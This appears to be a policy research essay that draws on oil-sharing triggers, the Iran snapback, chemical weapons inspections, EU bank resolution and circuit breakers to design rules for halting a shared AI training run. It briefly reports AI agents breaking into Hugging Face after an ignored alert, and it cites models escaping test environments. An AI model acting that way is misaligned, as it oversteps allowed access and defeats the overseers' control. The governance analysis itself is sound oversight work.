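| Uprising in Libya, mid-February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About 4 months |
| Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 1 March and 1 April 2022 | 5 days for the first release, 36 for the second |
| War with Iran, 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 days |

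The delay in 1990 annoyed some observers. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) complained that the agency had looked for a shortage and found none, and called the 7% threshold arbitrary and loosely measured. The agency could fairly reply that although Iraq and Kuwait had supplied about 11% of members' oil imports, other producers, especially Saudi Arabia, had raised their output enough to keep the market supplied. Prices still doubled in two months because buyers feared a future shortage.

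The release in January 1991 is a better model for custodians of a shared training run than the treaty's own timetable. On 11 January the Board approved a plan for 2.5 million barrels a day that set each country's contribution, from 1.125 million for the United States to 1,000 for Iceland. The plan also let the executive director, Helga Steeg, start it if fighting broke out. She consulted the governments by telephone and activated it on 17 January, the day the bombing began. This pre-delegated authority worked quickly because the governments had already settled what each would do. Countries had 15 days to put the measures into effect, and the Board ended them on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped.

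The United States and Germany sold only about half of the oil they offered, but the offer was enough to reassure the market. A promise to stop an AI training run, by contrast, has no effect until the chips stop running.

### The release of March 2026

In 2025 about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. By 11 March 2026, exports through it had fallen below 10% of their pre-war level, according to the IEA (2026). The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, had called an extraordinary meeting of members on 10 March. According to *Statement by IEA Executive Director Fatih Birol*, energy ministers from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, discussed releasing oil stocks in Paris the same day. On 11 March all 32 IEA members agreed to make 400 million barrels available, the largest release in the agency's history.

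On 11 March, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced that Japan would start releasing oil reserves on 16 March without waiting for the IEA's formal approval, according to Reuters' *Japan to release part of oil reserves ahead of IEA-led decision* (2026). This was the first time Japan had acted independently since it began stockpiling in 1978, according to Bernama's *Japan to Release Oil Reserves as Early as Monday* (2026). The IEA's decision came the same day as Takaichi's announcement, so Japan gained little time, but its government had shown that it would not let a slow partner delay it. Japan could act alone because it controlled its own oil, whereas a custodian of a shared training run could not do so under a 3-of-5 rule.

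Releasing the oil took longer than deciding to release it. The IEA (2026) said on 15 March that members in Asia and Oceania would make their oil available immediately, and members in Europe and the Americas from the end of the month. By May about 164 million barrels had reached the market, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* (2026). On 7 October, almost seven months after the decision, members agreed to speed up the release of the rest, about 100 million barrels, and to give priority to diesel.

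Abnett and Hansen report in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (2026) that the G7 had agreed on a release of the same size five days earlier, after President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports if other countries did not put more fuel on the market. Even without a formal veto, a member with a large share of the supply could pressure the rest by threatening to withhold it. A country with half the chips in a shared training run could do the same.

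### Was the 7% condition met?

The members' loss in 2026 probably passed 7%. Before the war the world used about 101 million barrels a day, according to 2 News' *Oil Prices*, so 7% would be about 7 million. By May, Gulf producers had halted production of more than 14 million barrels a day, or about 14% of the world's prewar use. Other producers would have had to replace half of that to bring the world's loss below 7%, and most of the world's spare capacity is in the Gulf.

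This is only a rough test, because the treaty's trigger is based on the supplies of IEA members, not the whole world's. China and India buy much of the Gulf's oil but are not members, and the United States and Canada produce much of their own, so members may have lost a smaller share of their supplies than the world did. But when detailed data are missing, the method in the agency's manual is to assume that members lose the same share as everyone else, which would put their loss well above 7%.

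The IEA's announcement of 11 March mentions neither the threshold nor a finding. One likely explanation is the 1995 policy, under which the Board should consider releasing stocks first. Lantzke's letter suggests another, that officials in early March could still have hoped the strait would soon reopen. That hope became harder to defend as the months passed, but by then the release was well under way. According to AOG Digital's *IEA Weighs Further Oil Stock Releases as War on Iran Continues*, Birol also said that no particular oil price would trigger a further release, so the agency was relying on judgement throughout.

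The formal procedure might not have been much faster. If the Secretariat had made a finding on 28 February, the Board would have had until 8 March to stop the measures, and members until 23 March to carry them out. That would have settled the decision three days sooner, but only if officials had been willing on the first day of the war to predict a long closure.

### Why the trigger has gone unused

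A trigger may go unused because officials dislike what would follow and so avoid making the finding. It may also go unused because governments act voluntarily, knowing that the trigger would otherwise force them to.

Sweden's case supports the first explanation, because the Board did not act when the shortfall exceeded 7%, and the agency then narrowed the trigger. Under the treaty, the Secretariat also answers to the governments that a finding would burden, and the Board appoints the Secretariat's director. The ministers' statement of December 1980 supports the second explanation, because they took voluntary measures partly to keep members from needing the trigger.

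The Secretariat's calculations from 2026 would help to settle the question. If they showed that the group's loss was above 7% for several months and officials made no finding, that would be strong evidence of avoidance, whereas a loss below 7% would mean officials had nothing to avoid. Minutes of the March meetings could show whether any government argued for releasing stocks to escape compulsory sharing.

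The timing of past releases is weaker evidence. If fear of the trigger made governments act sooner, they should have acted fastest when losses were close to 7%. But they took only four days after Katrina and five after the invasion of Ukraine, when losses were far smaller, and 11 days in 2026. This counts against the second explanation, though five crises are too few to prove much, and a hurricane's damage is easier to assess than the length of a war.

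### Writing a trigger that officials will use

Officials would be just as reluctant to activate a trigger for halting AI training if the consequences were drastic. Governments could avoid compulsory oil sharing by releasing reserves. Custodians of a training run would also have milder options, such as closer monitoring, but these might not remove the danger. An official is more likely to make a finding that causes a 24-hour pause than one that ends the project.

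The treaty could also make it harder for the official to delay. Instruments at each site could send the relevant measurement to every custodian at once, so that nobody could hide a bad result. If a custodian asked for a finding and got no answer within an hour, the treaty could treat the silence as a finding. But this would let any one country stop the run by asking when the official couldn't answer in time, so it would be safer to require two countries to ask together.

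The IEA's voting rules would need adjusting too. If the nine founders in Forethought's plan copied the group-wide rule with one vote each, stopping a halt would take seven votes, so any three founders could keep it in force. Under the stricter rule for a single country, stopping a halt would take all nine votes, so one founder could prolong it for as long as the finding stood. If the plan's weighted votes counted as well, the United States alone could prolong a halt under either rule, because the other eight hold only 48% of the votes and would need 60%. Each halt should therefore expire after a day or so unless the official makes a fresh finding.

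Shortening the deadlines would be the hardest part. Cutting each 48-hour step to one hour would reduce the decision time from eight days to four hours, but the custodians would still have to understand the evidence in that time. The IEA has run regular emergency exercises since 2002 to train officials in its procedures, according to its *Oil security and emergency response*. Custodians would need to rehearse with real measurements from the cluster, including ambiguous ones, before they could expect an official to make a finding within an hour.

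## Measures that take effect unless a vote stops them: Iran sanctions and chemical weapons inspections

In 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom restored UN sanctions on Iran through a procedure that brought them back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Iran's allies on the Council could not veto the result, but Russia and China have since treated the sanctions as void and blocked the experts who would have monitored them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it within 12 hours, but countries have avoided requesting such inspections.

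### How the snapback turned the veto around

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In return, the Security Council agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto any new sanctions. To avoid this, the negotiators had the Council vote instead on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that they would return if the vote failed.

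This "snapback" is part of Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. The text, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out four steps:

1. A country in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
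3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Suppose Britain notifies the Council and Russia wants to protect Iran. Russia has no sanctions resolution to veto. To continue the sanctions relief, it needs a resolution with nine votes, which Britain can veto. Britain can also veto any other resolution Russia proposes to gain time. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto" (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*).

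Each of the five permanent members could therefore restore the sanctions alone, even if the other 14 Council members disagreed. Permanent members that supported Iran could not use their vetoes to prevent this. Germany could start the procedure but had no veto, so it needed either a permanent member to veto continued relief or at least seven of the fifteen members to withhold their votes. Once the sanctions were back, the Council could lift them only through an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

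The notifying country also did not have to prove anything, because the resolution refers only to what that country "believes". This avoids the long arguments over evidence that delayed the IAEA Board. However, the resolution offers little protection against a mistaken or dishonest accusation beyond the Council's stated intention to consider the views of the countries involved and of an advisory board.

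The 30-day period was a political choice, and the UN Charter would have allowed the Council to choose five days or even five hours. Resolution 2231 contains a second reverse vote, under which the deal's joint commission made recommendations on proposals to supply Iran with certain nuclear goods, and these took effect unless the Council rejected them within five working days. The longer period for sanctions gave Iran and its accusers time to settle, and the accuser could call off the snapback by telling the Council that the dispute was settled.

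### The failed attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020. Most other Council members dismissed the attempt because they no longer considered the United States a participant, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). The sanctions relief continued for another five years.

The American case was stronger than that reception suggests. Craft (2020), the US ambassador to the UN, pointed out in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* that Resolution 2231 names the United States in its list of participants. The resolution gives the right of notification to any "participant State", a term that excludes the European Union. Craft argued that the drafters could also have excluded a country that left the deal, but chose not to. The deal was also a non-binding political arrangement, so in Craft's view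 leaving it could not cancel a right under a binding resolution.

The other members' position made sense, because if Craft was right, a country that had stopped keeping its side of the deal could end the deal for everyone who still wanted it. The resolution did not say who should settle such a dispute, and on Craft's reading the sanctions would return even if nobody called a vote on continuing the relief.

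Davenport (2025), in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, describes the snapback as a process that cannot be blocked. In 2020, governments got around this by denying that the process had begun. A treaty for a shared training run would need to specify whether a country can still call a halt after it leaves the project or stops meeting its obligations.

### Thirty days in 2025

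The three European countries had started the deal's own dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran dropped the last operational limits on its nuclear programme. They later suspended the procedure and spent years trying to save the deal. The right to use the snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | France, Germany and the United Kingdom notify the Council |
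| 8 September | South Korea, which holds the Council presidency, circulates a resolution to continue the relief |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree on an arrangement for resuming cooperation |
| 19 September | The resolution fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Chinese and Russian resolution to extend the deal by six months fails by the same margin |
| 27 September, 8 p.m. in New York | The sanctions return; it is midnight on 28 September in Greenwich Mean Time |

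According to Security Council Report, the Europeans chose the end of August partly so the process would finish before Russia took over the Council presidency in October. In their letter, they said Iran had more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. They had offered to postpone the snapback if Iran let inspectors back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

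Iran countered in September that it would begin diluting that uranium only after the Council lifted all sanctions and abolished the snapback, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran*. European diplomats did not consider this offer serious because they would have had to give up their leverage first.

Each resolution fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so neither failed because of a veto. The reverse vote still mattered because the nine members who voted against the relief were enough to pass an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

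The 30-day clock worked as planned once the Europeans started it, but they took much longer to decide to start it. They sent their letter 77 days after the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, and more than five and a half years after they opened the dispute procedure. They kept the snapback in reserve as a bargaining tool, as the IAEA Board did with its referrals, until it was about to expire and they had to choose whether to use it.

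### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

Iran's president called the return of the sanctions "unfair, unjust, and illegal". Iran also said it would suspend the arrangement it had just made with the IAEA (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

Iran, Russia and China made two main arguments against the snapback. The first was that the Europeans had lost their right to use it by breaking their own commitments, for instance by keeping some national sanctions. A similar argument was made against the United States in 2020, but the United States had left the deal and the Europeans had not. The second argument, which Russia pressed, was that the Europeans had not exhausted the dispute procedure. Britain's ambassador replied that the resolution required only a notification, according to Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions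 relief*.

The European reading fits Resolution 2231 better, because the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure. But the deal itself puts that procedure before a notification to the Council, so the objection had some basis.

The UN's staff accepted the European position. They recorded the sanctions as back in force from 27 September and restored the list of sanctioned people and companies, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia and China insist that all Council involvement in the Iranian nuclear issue ended on 18 October 2025.

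Their refusal has severely weakened the Council's monitoring. A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions with help from a panel of experts. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings in its first nine months. In that time, Russia and China apparently opposed all eight proposed experts and an American update to the sanctions list. They also blocked the committee's report, which required consensus. The committee did allow 13 exemptions from the asset freeze because nobody formally objected, although Russia and China wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee.

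The committee still had no chair in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Eleven members supported a one-year extension of the expert panel, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September. The panel therefore ended before anyone had served on it, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The dispute had already delayed agreement on who should chair the Council's other committees, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

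Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). They probably still have some effect through the governments and banks that respect them. But VOA reports that a US ambassador has accused Russia of breaching the restored sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

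Part of the trouble is that the reverse vote covered only the return of the sanctions. Appointing the chair and experts and approving reports still required agreement, so Russia and China could block each of these steps. Sievers and Daws note that some sanctions committees have used "negative consensus", under which a proposal passes unless all the members reject it. If Resolution 2231 had applied that rule to the experts, Russia and China alone could not have kept them out.

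### An inspection that takes 31 votes to stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, possessing or using chemical weapons. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry it out.

The country that wants the inspection sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council, which has 41 member countries. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Three-quarters of all its members must vote to stop it, and they may do so only if the Council considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

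Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, which is three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members, rounded up. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by abstaining or not attending. Most other important decisions need two-thirds of the members, or 28, to vote in favour. Under that rule, 14 members could block an inspection.

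The treaty also saves time by having the vote and the preparations happen at the same time. The Director-General must acknowledge a request within an hour, and staff start preparing as soon as the paperwork is complete. The Executive Council's discussion must not delay them. Getting inside the site takes longer. *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the later deadlines.

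| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Director-General tells the accused country which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |
| The country starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team arrives |
| The country brings the team to the edge of the site | 24 hours after arrival for a site it has already declared, 36 hours for others |
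| The two sides settle any dispute about the site's boundary | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The country lets the team in | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it starts, unless the country agrees to more time |

A country that uses every delay can therefore keep inspectors out for five days after the first notice. Inspectors can get into a declared chemical plant much sooner, about 27 hours after they arrive in the country. The country may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. Inspectors can still learn a good deal at a chemical plant from air and soil samples, but logging off the computers at an AI data centre would hide most of what they had come to see.

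### Why countries have avoided challenge inspections

No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the treaty came into force. In July 2025 the OPCW was still reporting to its members on its readiness to conduct one (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

Members have had gentler options. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the OPCW dealt with many shortcomings through informal questions, technical help and targets for fixing them. Trapp, who advised on the treaty's negotiation and worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks this worked well until the use of chemical weapons in Syria divided the members. A country can also ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member, which has ten days to answer.

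Even in Syria, governments did not request a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Under the treaty's deadlines, inspectors could have entered a suspected site within about that same week. But an inspection only establishes facts, and the governments presumably wanted to punish the attack and deter another.

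A request also carries risks for the country that makes it. The country must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies work. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused has had several days to clean up, the accused can claim it has been cleared. The Executive Council can consider making an accuser pay for an abusive request. Governments cannot avoid these risks by leaving the OPCW's staff to act, because only member states can start an investigation, as the organisation's head reminded them in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

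Although no country has requested an inspection, the rule may have led some governments to answer questions promptly or avoid cheating, because they knew that an inspection could follow. But it deters governments only if they believe that other countries would request one, and each serious accusation that passes without a request makes that harder to believe.

### The opposite rule in the test-ban treaty

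Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours of a request. Any 22 members can therefore prevent an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. If the treaty used the chemical weapons rule, 39 members would have to vote against an inspection to stop it.

The stricter rule protects countries from harassment, which matters when the site may be a military base. It also risks the kind of delay that affected the IAEA Board, where governments preferred not to take sides. If 20 members supported an inspection, 15 opposed it and 16 abstained, it would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but fail under the test-ban rule.

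Nobody can yet compare how the rules work in practice, because the test-ban treaty has never come into force and there are no reported uses of the chemical weapons rule.

### Using a reverse vote to halt training

Each rule would have a more extreme effect in a small group. The table applies the rules to the nine founders in Forethought's plan, with one vote each.

| Rule | What it would take to stop a run | Who could control the outcome |
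|---|---|---|
| Test-ban | Six founders vote for a halt | Any four can prevent it |
| Chemical weapons | One founder requests a halt, and fewer than seven vote against it | The requester and one ally can keep the halt in force |
| Snapback, with a veto for every founder | One founder requests a halt | The requester can keep it in force alone |

Under the chemical weapons rule, cancelling a halt would take three-quarters of the nine founders, which rounds up to seven votes. The accuser and the accused do not vote, so all seven remaining founders would have to agree. A simple majority of those seven would be safer, because four founders could then cancel a mistaken halt. The halt would still stand if founders did not vote or could not decide.

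Custodians would also have to decide whether the chips stop before or after the vote. Under the snapback and the chemical weapons rule, members can object before the measure takes effect. Even a 12-hour wait could be too long in an AI emergency. Stopping the chips first would avoid that delay, but it would let any one founder halt the run until the vote.

The treaty could ration that power. Suppose each founder could call one halt alone every 30 days, and the halt ended after 12 hours unless enough others backed it. One country could then stop the project for at most 12 hours a month, or 1.7% of the time. If all nine used their halts at different times, they would stop it for four and a half days, or 15%. Such halts would be a real nuisance, but far less useful for blackmail than an unlimited right to stop the project. A founder that had used its halt could still call another with a second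 country's support.

A government that disliked a halt might argue, as Russia did in 2025, that the request was invalid. The treaty should keep the chips off while a named person or panel decides whether it was valid, with a deadline of hours. Custodians should also appoint their inspectors and agree on who will chair the investigation before training begins. Otherwise, an objecting country could accept the halt and then prevent anyone from finding out what had gone wrong.

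Governments' reluctance to call a halt is harder to remove through the wording of a treaty. The treaty could let the project's own inspectors call a short halt, so that no government has to accuse a partner in public. If every founder also had to call a halt during rehearsals, a real request would look less like a hostile act.

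## Closing a bank overnight and halting a stock market automatically

Governments are often reluctant to accuse one another, so a halt that depends on one of them acting may come too late. In finance, an agency can order some halts, and a formula triggers others. In June 2017 an EU agency took over a failing Spanish bank and sold it overnight for one euro. In March 2020 US stock exchanges automatically stopped trading four times because share prices had fallen by 7%. China tried a similar rule in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days.

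### How the EU closes a bank

A bank can fail within days if its customers rush to withdraw their money, and an ordinary bankruptcy could lock them out of their accounts. The EU has a faster procedure called resolution. Officials take control of the bank, make its shareholders and then some of its lenders bear the losses, and keep its essential services running. Since 2016 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, has had this power over the largest banks in the euro area.

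This authority is delegated in advance and tightly limited. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014), the Board may act only if a bank is failing or likely to fail, nothing else would save it in time, and resolution is in the public interest. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises large banks, normally decides whether a bank is failing. If it has not done so, the Board can give notice that it intends to make the finding itself, and may proceed if the ECB does not respond within three days. The oil-sharing treaty also allows three days for a finding, but a country that gets no answer must then win a majority vote, whereas the EU rule lets a second agency decide.

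If the conditions are met, the Board must adopt a scheme for the bank and send it at once to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The remaining steps have deadlines measured in hours.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Commission may ask the Council, where member governments vote, to object that resolution is not in the public interest, or to rule on a large change in the use of the common rescue fund | 12 hours after receiving the scheme |
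| The Council votes on any such request | 24 hours after the Commission receives the scheme |
| The Commission endorses the scheme or objects to its policy choices | 24 hours after receiving the scheme |
| The Board rewrites the scheme if the Commission objects or the Council changes the funding | 8 more hours |

The scheme goes ahead unless a simple majority of the Council, now 14 of the 27 governments, objects, and the Council can vote only if the Commission asks it to. The bank's home country has no veto. The Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016/228* (2016) provides for a written vote because the deadline is so short. The Commission, however, must actively endorse the scheme before it has legal force.

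### Banco Popular, 6–7 June 2017

Banco Popular was a large Spanish bank with many bad loans. On 3 February 2017 it reported a loss of almost €3.5 billion for 2016. Credit-rating agencies downgraded it, customers withdrew deposits, and on 12 May its reserve of cash and easily sold assets fell below the legal minimum.

Most of the timeline below comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024). The time when the European Commission received the scheme comes from its *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017).

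| Date and time in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 May | The Board hires the accounting firm Deloitte to value the bank, and demands the bank's data |
| 3 June | The Board tells FROB, Spain's authority for failing banks, to approach five possible buyers |
| 5 June | The bank asks the Bank of Spain for emergency loans in the morning and for more in the afternoon; it receives only part of the money |
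| 6 June | The ECB finds that the bank is failing or likely to fail, and the bank's directors agree |
| 6 June | Deloitte delivers its valuation, and one of the last two possible buyers drops out |
| 6 June, midnight | FROB's deadline for bids passes |
| 7 June, 3:12 a.m. | Banco Santander, another Spanish bank, offers €1 |
| 7 June, 5:13 a.m. | The Board sends its scheme to the Commission |
| 7 June, about 8:05 a.m. | News of the completed sale is public |

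The last of these times comes from a Swiss financial site's copy of the announcement by the Single Resolution Board (2017). The announcement describes the transfer of the bank as already done, so the Commission probably used less than three of its 24 hours. The Spanish stock exchange opened at nine, and Banco Popular's customers could use their accounts as usual.

According to the European Central Bank's *ECB determined Banco Popular Español S.A. was failing or likely to fail* (2017), the reason for the finding was that the bank would soon have been unable to pay its debts. By then, 123 days had passed since the bank reported its losses, and two weeks since the Board had hired Deloitte. The decision took one night, after months spent recognising the failure and preparing for it.

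### Why one night was enough

The Board had written a plan for Banco Popular in December 2016 but didn't follow it. The plan favoured a "bail-in", which rescues a bank by cancelling some of its debts or turning them into shares. By June the Board thought a bail-in no longer suited a bank that was running out of cash, so it sold the bank instead. The preparations of the previous two weeks helped more than the plan, because when the ECB made its finding, the Board already had a valuer at work and a possible buyer with access to the bank's files. Custodians of an AI training run should likewise prepare more than one way to stop it.

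The Board can also legally require a bank, its employees and its contractors to provide information, and none of them can refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. The ECB was already supervising Banco Popular directly. Most custodians of a training run would know far less about the sites in other countries than the Board and the ECB knew about the bank.

The legal test did not require the Board to establish who had caused the bank's problems, or even that its debts exceeded its assets, because a bank can own enough on paper and still run out of cash. By contrast, when Sweden asked for oil in 1979, other governments argued about whether it had caused its own shortage. Like the bank test, an AI treaty could allow a halt without first establishing who was to blame, for example when a site stops reporting or a model breaks out of its test environment.

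The Board was also able to act on rough numbers. Deloitte's best estimate of the bank's value was minus €2 billion, within a range of minus €8.2 billion to plus €1.3 billion. The law allows a provisional valuation in an emergency and requires a fuller one afterwards, although the Board later decided that a fuller one was unnecessary in this case.

The Commission could approve the scheme quickly because its representative had attended the Board's meetings and seen the drafts. Its decision is about a page long and consists mostly of agreement with the Board. Investors argued that the Commission had not really examined the scheme, but judges rejected this argument because the Commission had been involved earlier. If governments want to approve a halt within an hour, their representatives will need to see the evidence as it comes in.

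Preparation can cause harm if people hear about it. According to the EU law, news of an inquiry into a bank could be enough to damage it. On 23 May the Board's chair, Elke König, answered questions about Banco Popular on Bloomberg television, and investors later accused the Board of leaking confidential information. The judges found no proof that a leak had occurred or that one had caused the rush of withdrawals. In an AI project, a member that learned of plans for a halt might copy the weights before the halt. Custodians could reduce this risk by preparing for a halt routinely, so that the preparations would not signal a particular emergency.

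### How much power an agency may have

The sale led to about 100 lawsuits, which raised the question of whether an agency should have had so much power. Since the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, EU courts have allowed the main institutions to delegate tasks to agencies, but not responsibility for policy. In June 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed five test cases. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme* (2022), the General Court found the arrangement lawful because the Commission or the Council must approve the scheme's policy choices.

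The General Court also said that investors could challenge the Board's scheme directly, but the higher Court of Justice overruled this in June 2024. Investors must instead challenge the Commission's endorsement, which gives the scheme its legal force, though they can use any faults in the scheme as arguments. Anyone objecting to a halt in an AI project would also need to know whose decision to challenge, especially if one body proposes the halt and another approves it.

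In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to label the Latvian bank ABLV a money-laundering concern, which cut it off from payments in dollars. Ten days later the ECB found that the bank was failing or likely to fail, and on the same day the Board decided against resolution because it was not in the public interest. ABLV argued that the Board had no power to make that decision, and the Court of Justice ruled on the case in December 2025.

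The court disagreed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026). When the Board declines to act, it only judges whether the legal conditions are met. It does not choose how to divide the losses, and it spends none of the rescue fund. The Board may therefore decide alone to leave a failing bank to national law, but it needs the Commission's approval to step in.

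For an AI training run, the opposite arrangement would make more sense. A treaty could let one official order a short halt but require a second to agree before anyone dismisses a serious alert. A training run can resume from a saved copy after a one-day halt, whereas Banco Popular's shareholders could not get their shares back. Carrying on after a warning could do far more damage than a short halt. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert and decided that the test could continue, and its agents later broke into Hugging Face.

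### Investors who learned of their losses afterwards

The Board cancelled all of Banco Popular's existing shares, which had a face value of about €2.1 billion, and one class of its bonds. It converted a second class of bonds into new shares, which Santander bought for €1. Nobody consulted the investors first. The General Court accepted that hearings would have slowed the rescue and put financial stability at risk. It also considered the investors' loss of property justified because the bank was failing and had no alternative to the rescue.

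In exchange, investors get a review afterwards, and a fund pays them the difference if they lost more than they would have in an ordinary insolvency. Deloitte made this comparison in June 2018, and investors could comment on it that November. In March 2020 the Single Resolution Board decided that it owed them nothing because they would have lost more in an insolvency, according to its case page (2017).

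Euronews (2023) reports that judges upheld Deloitte's comparison in November 2023 and rejected claims that the firm was biased. The investors' suspicion was understandable, since Deloitte had also valued the bank before the sale. Custodians would do better to appoint a reviewer who had no part in the original decision.

Investors also had trouble finding out why the Board had acted. The Board published its scheme with many figures blacked out, then released fuller versions in 2018. Aeris Invest, a shareholder from Luxembourg, complained that it had to sue before seeing the fuller versions and could not easily add new arguments later. The details of an AI emergency would be even more sensitive, because others might use them to build or steal a dangerous model. A small panel of security-cleared experts from several countries could examine them instead.

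Courts were still deciding legal questions about that night eight years later. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banco Popular* (2025) announces a September 2025 ruling that people who had sued the bank before its resolution could enforce their claims against Santander. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union distinguishes between actions brought by shareholders* contrasts them with shareholders who sued only afterwards. A review that takes years can still work when the remedy is money, but it would not help an AI project that had lost its lead to a rival during a mistaken halt. Custodians would therefore need a ruling within days.

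### A fast power that officials seldom use

Banco Popular is a best-case example of the procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Amending Regulation (EU) No 806/2014 as regards early intervention measures* (2026) acknowledges that authorities rarely use the EU's resolution rules and have usually dealt with failing small and medium-sized banks under national rules, often with taxpayers' money. It attributes this to poor incentives, since authorities have wide discretion over what is in the public interest and public money has been easier to obtain outside the EU procedure. The ECB has also seldom used its powers to intervene early, partly because it was unclear when they applied.

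*CMDI legislation published in the OJ* (Lovegrove, Born and Vester, 2026) reports that most of the changes will apply from 11 May 2028. The Commission will still have 24 hours to respond to a scheme. The main changes to the timetable come earlier in the process. The ECB must warn the Board as soon as it sees a material risk that a bank will fail. The Board will have an express power to look for buyers in advance, and can have a national authority draft a scheme before the bank fails.

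The new rules also favor resolution when the arguments are evenly balanced. Until now, resolution has had to serve the public interest better than ordinary insolvency. Under the new test, once officials see a risk to goals such as financial stability, resolution need only serve it equally well. An AI treaty could settle doubtful cases in a similar way, by requiring an official who cannot tell whether an alert is serious to order a short halt.

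### A stop that needs no decision

Stock exchanges use a simpler device, the market-wide circuit breaker, which suspends trading when share prices have fallen by a set amount. It is automatic, like the beam interlock on CERN's collider. The United States introduced circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. The current rules, according to JD Supra, are based on the day's fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

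| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

Before 2020, the circuit breaker had tripped only once, on 27 October 1997, under earlier thresholds, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, it tripped on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, a 7% fall in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and the exchanges then reopened without negotiating.

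Several competing companies run American stock exchanges, so the arrangement somewhat resembles split custody. An exchange that stayed open alone could take its rivals' business. They all stop because they have adopted common rules and follow the same index, under a single national regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commission asked the exchanges to study the four halts, and they delivered the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) a year after the halts occurred.

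*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found significant differences in when the exchanges reopened, even though they had common rules. If the sites in a training run can work alone, one that restarted early could get ahead of the others. Custodians should therefore have a single signal for restarting, as well as one for stopping.

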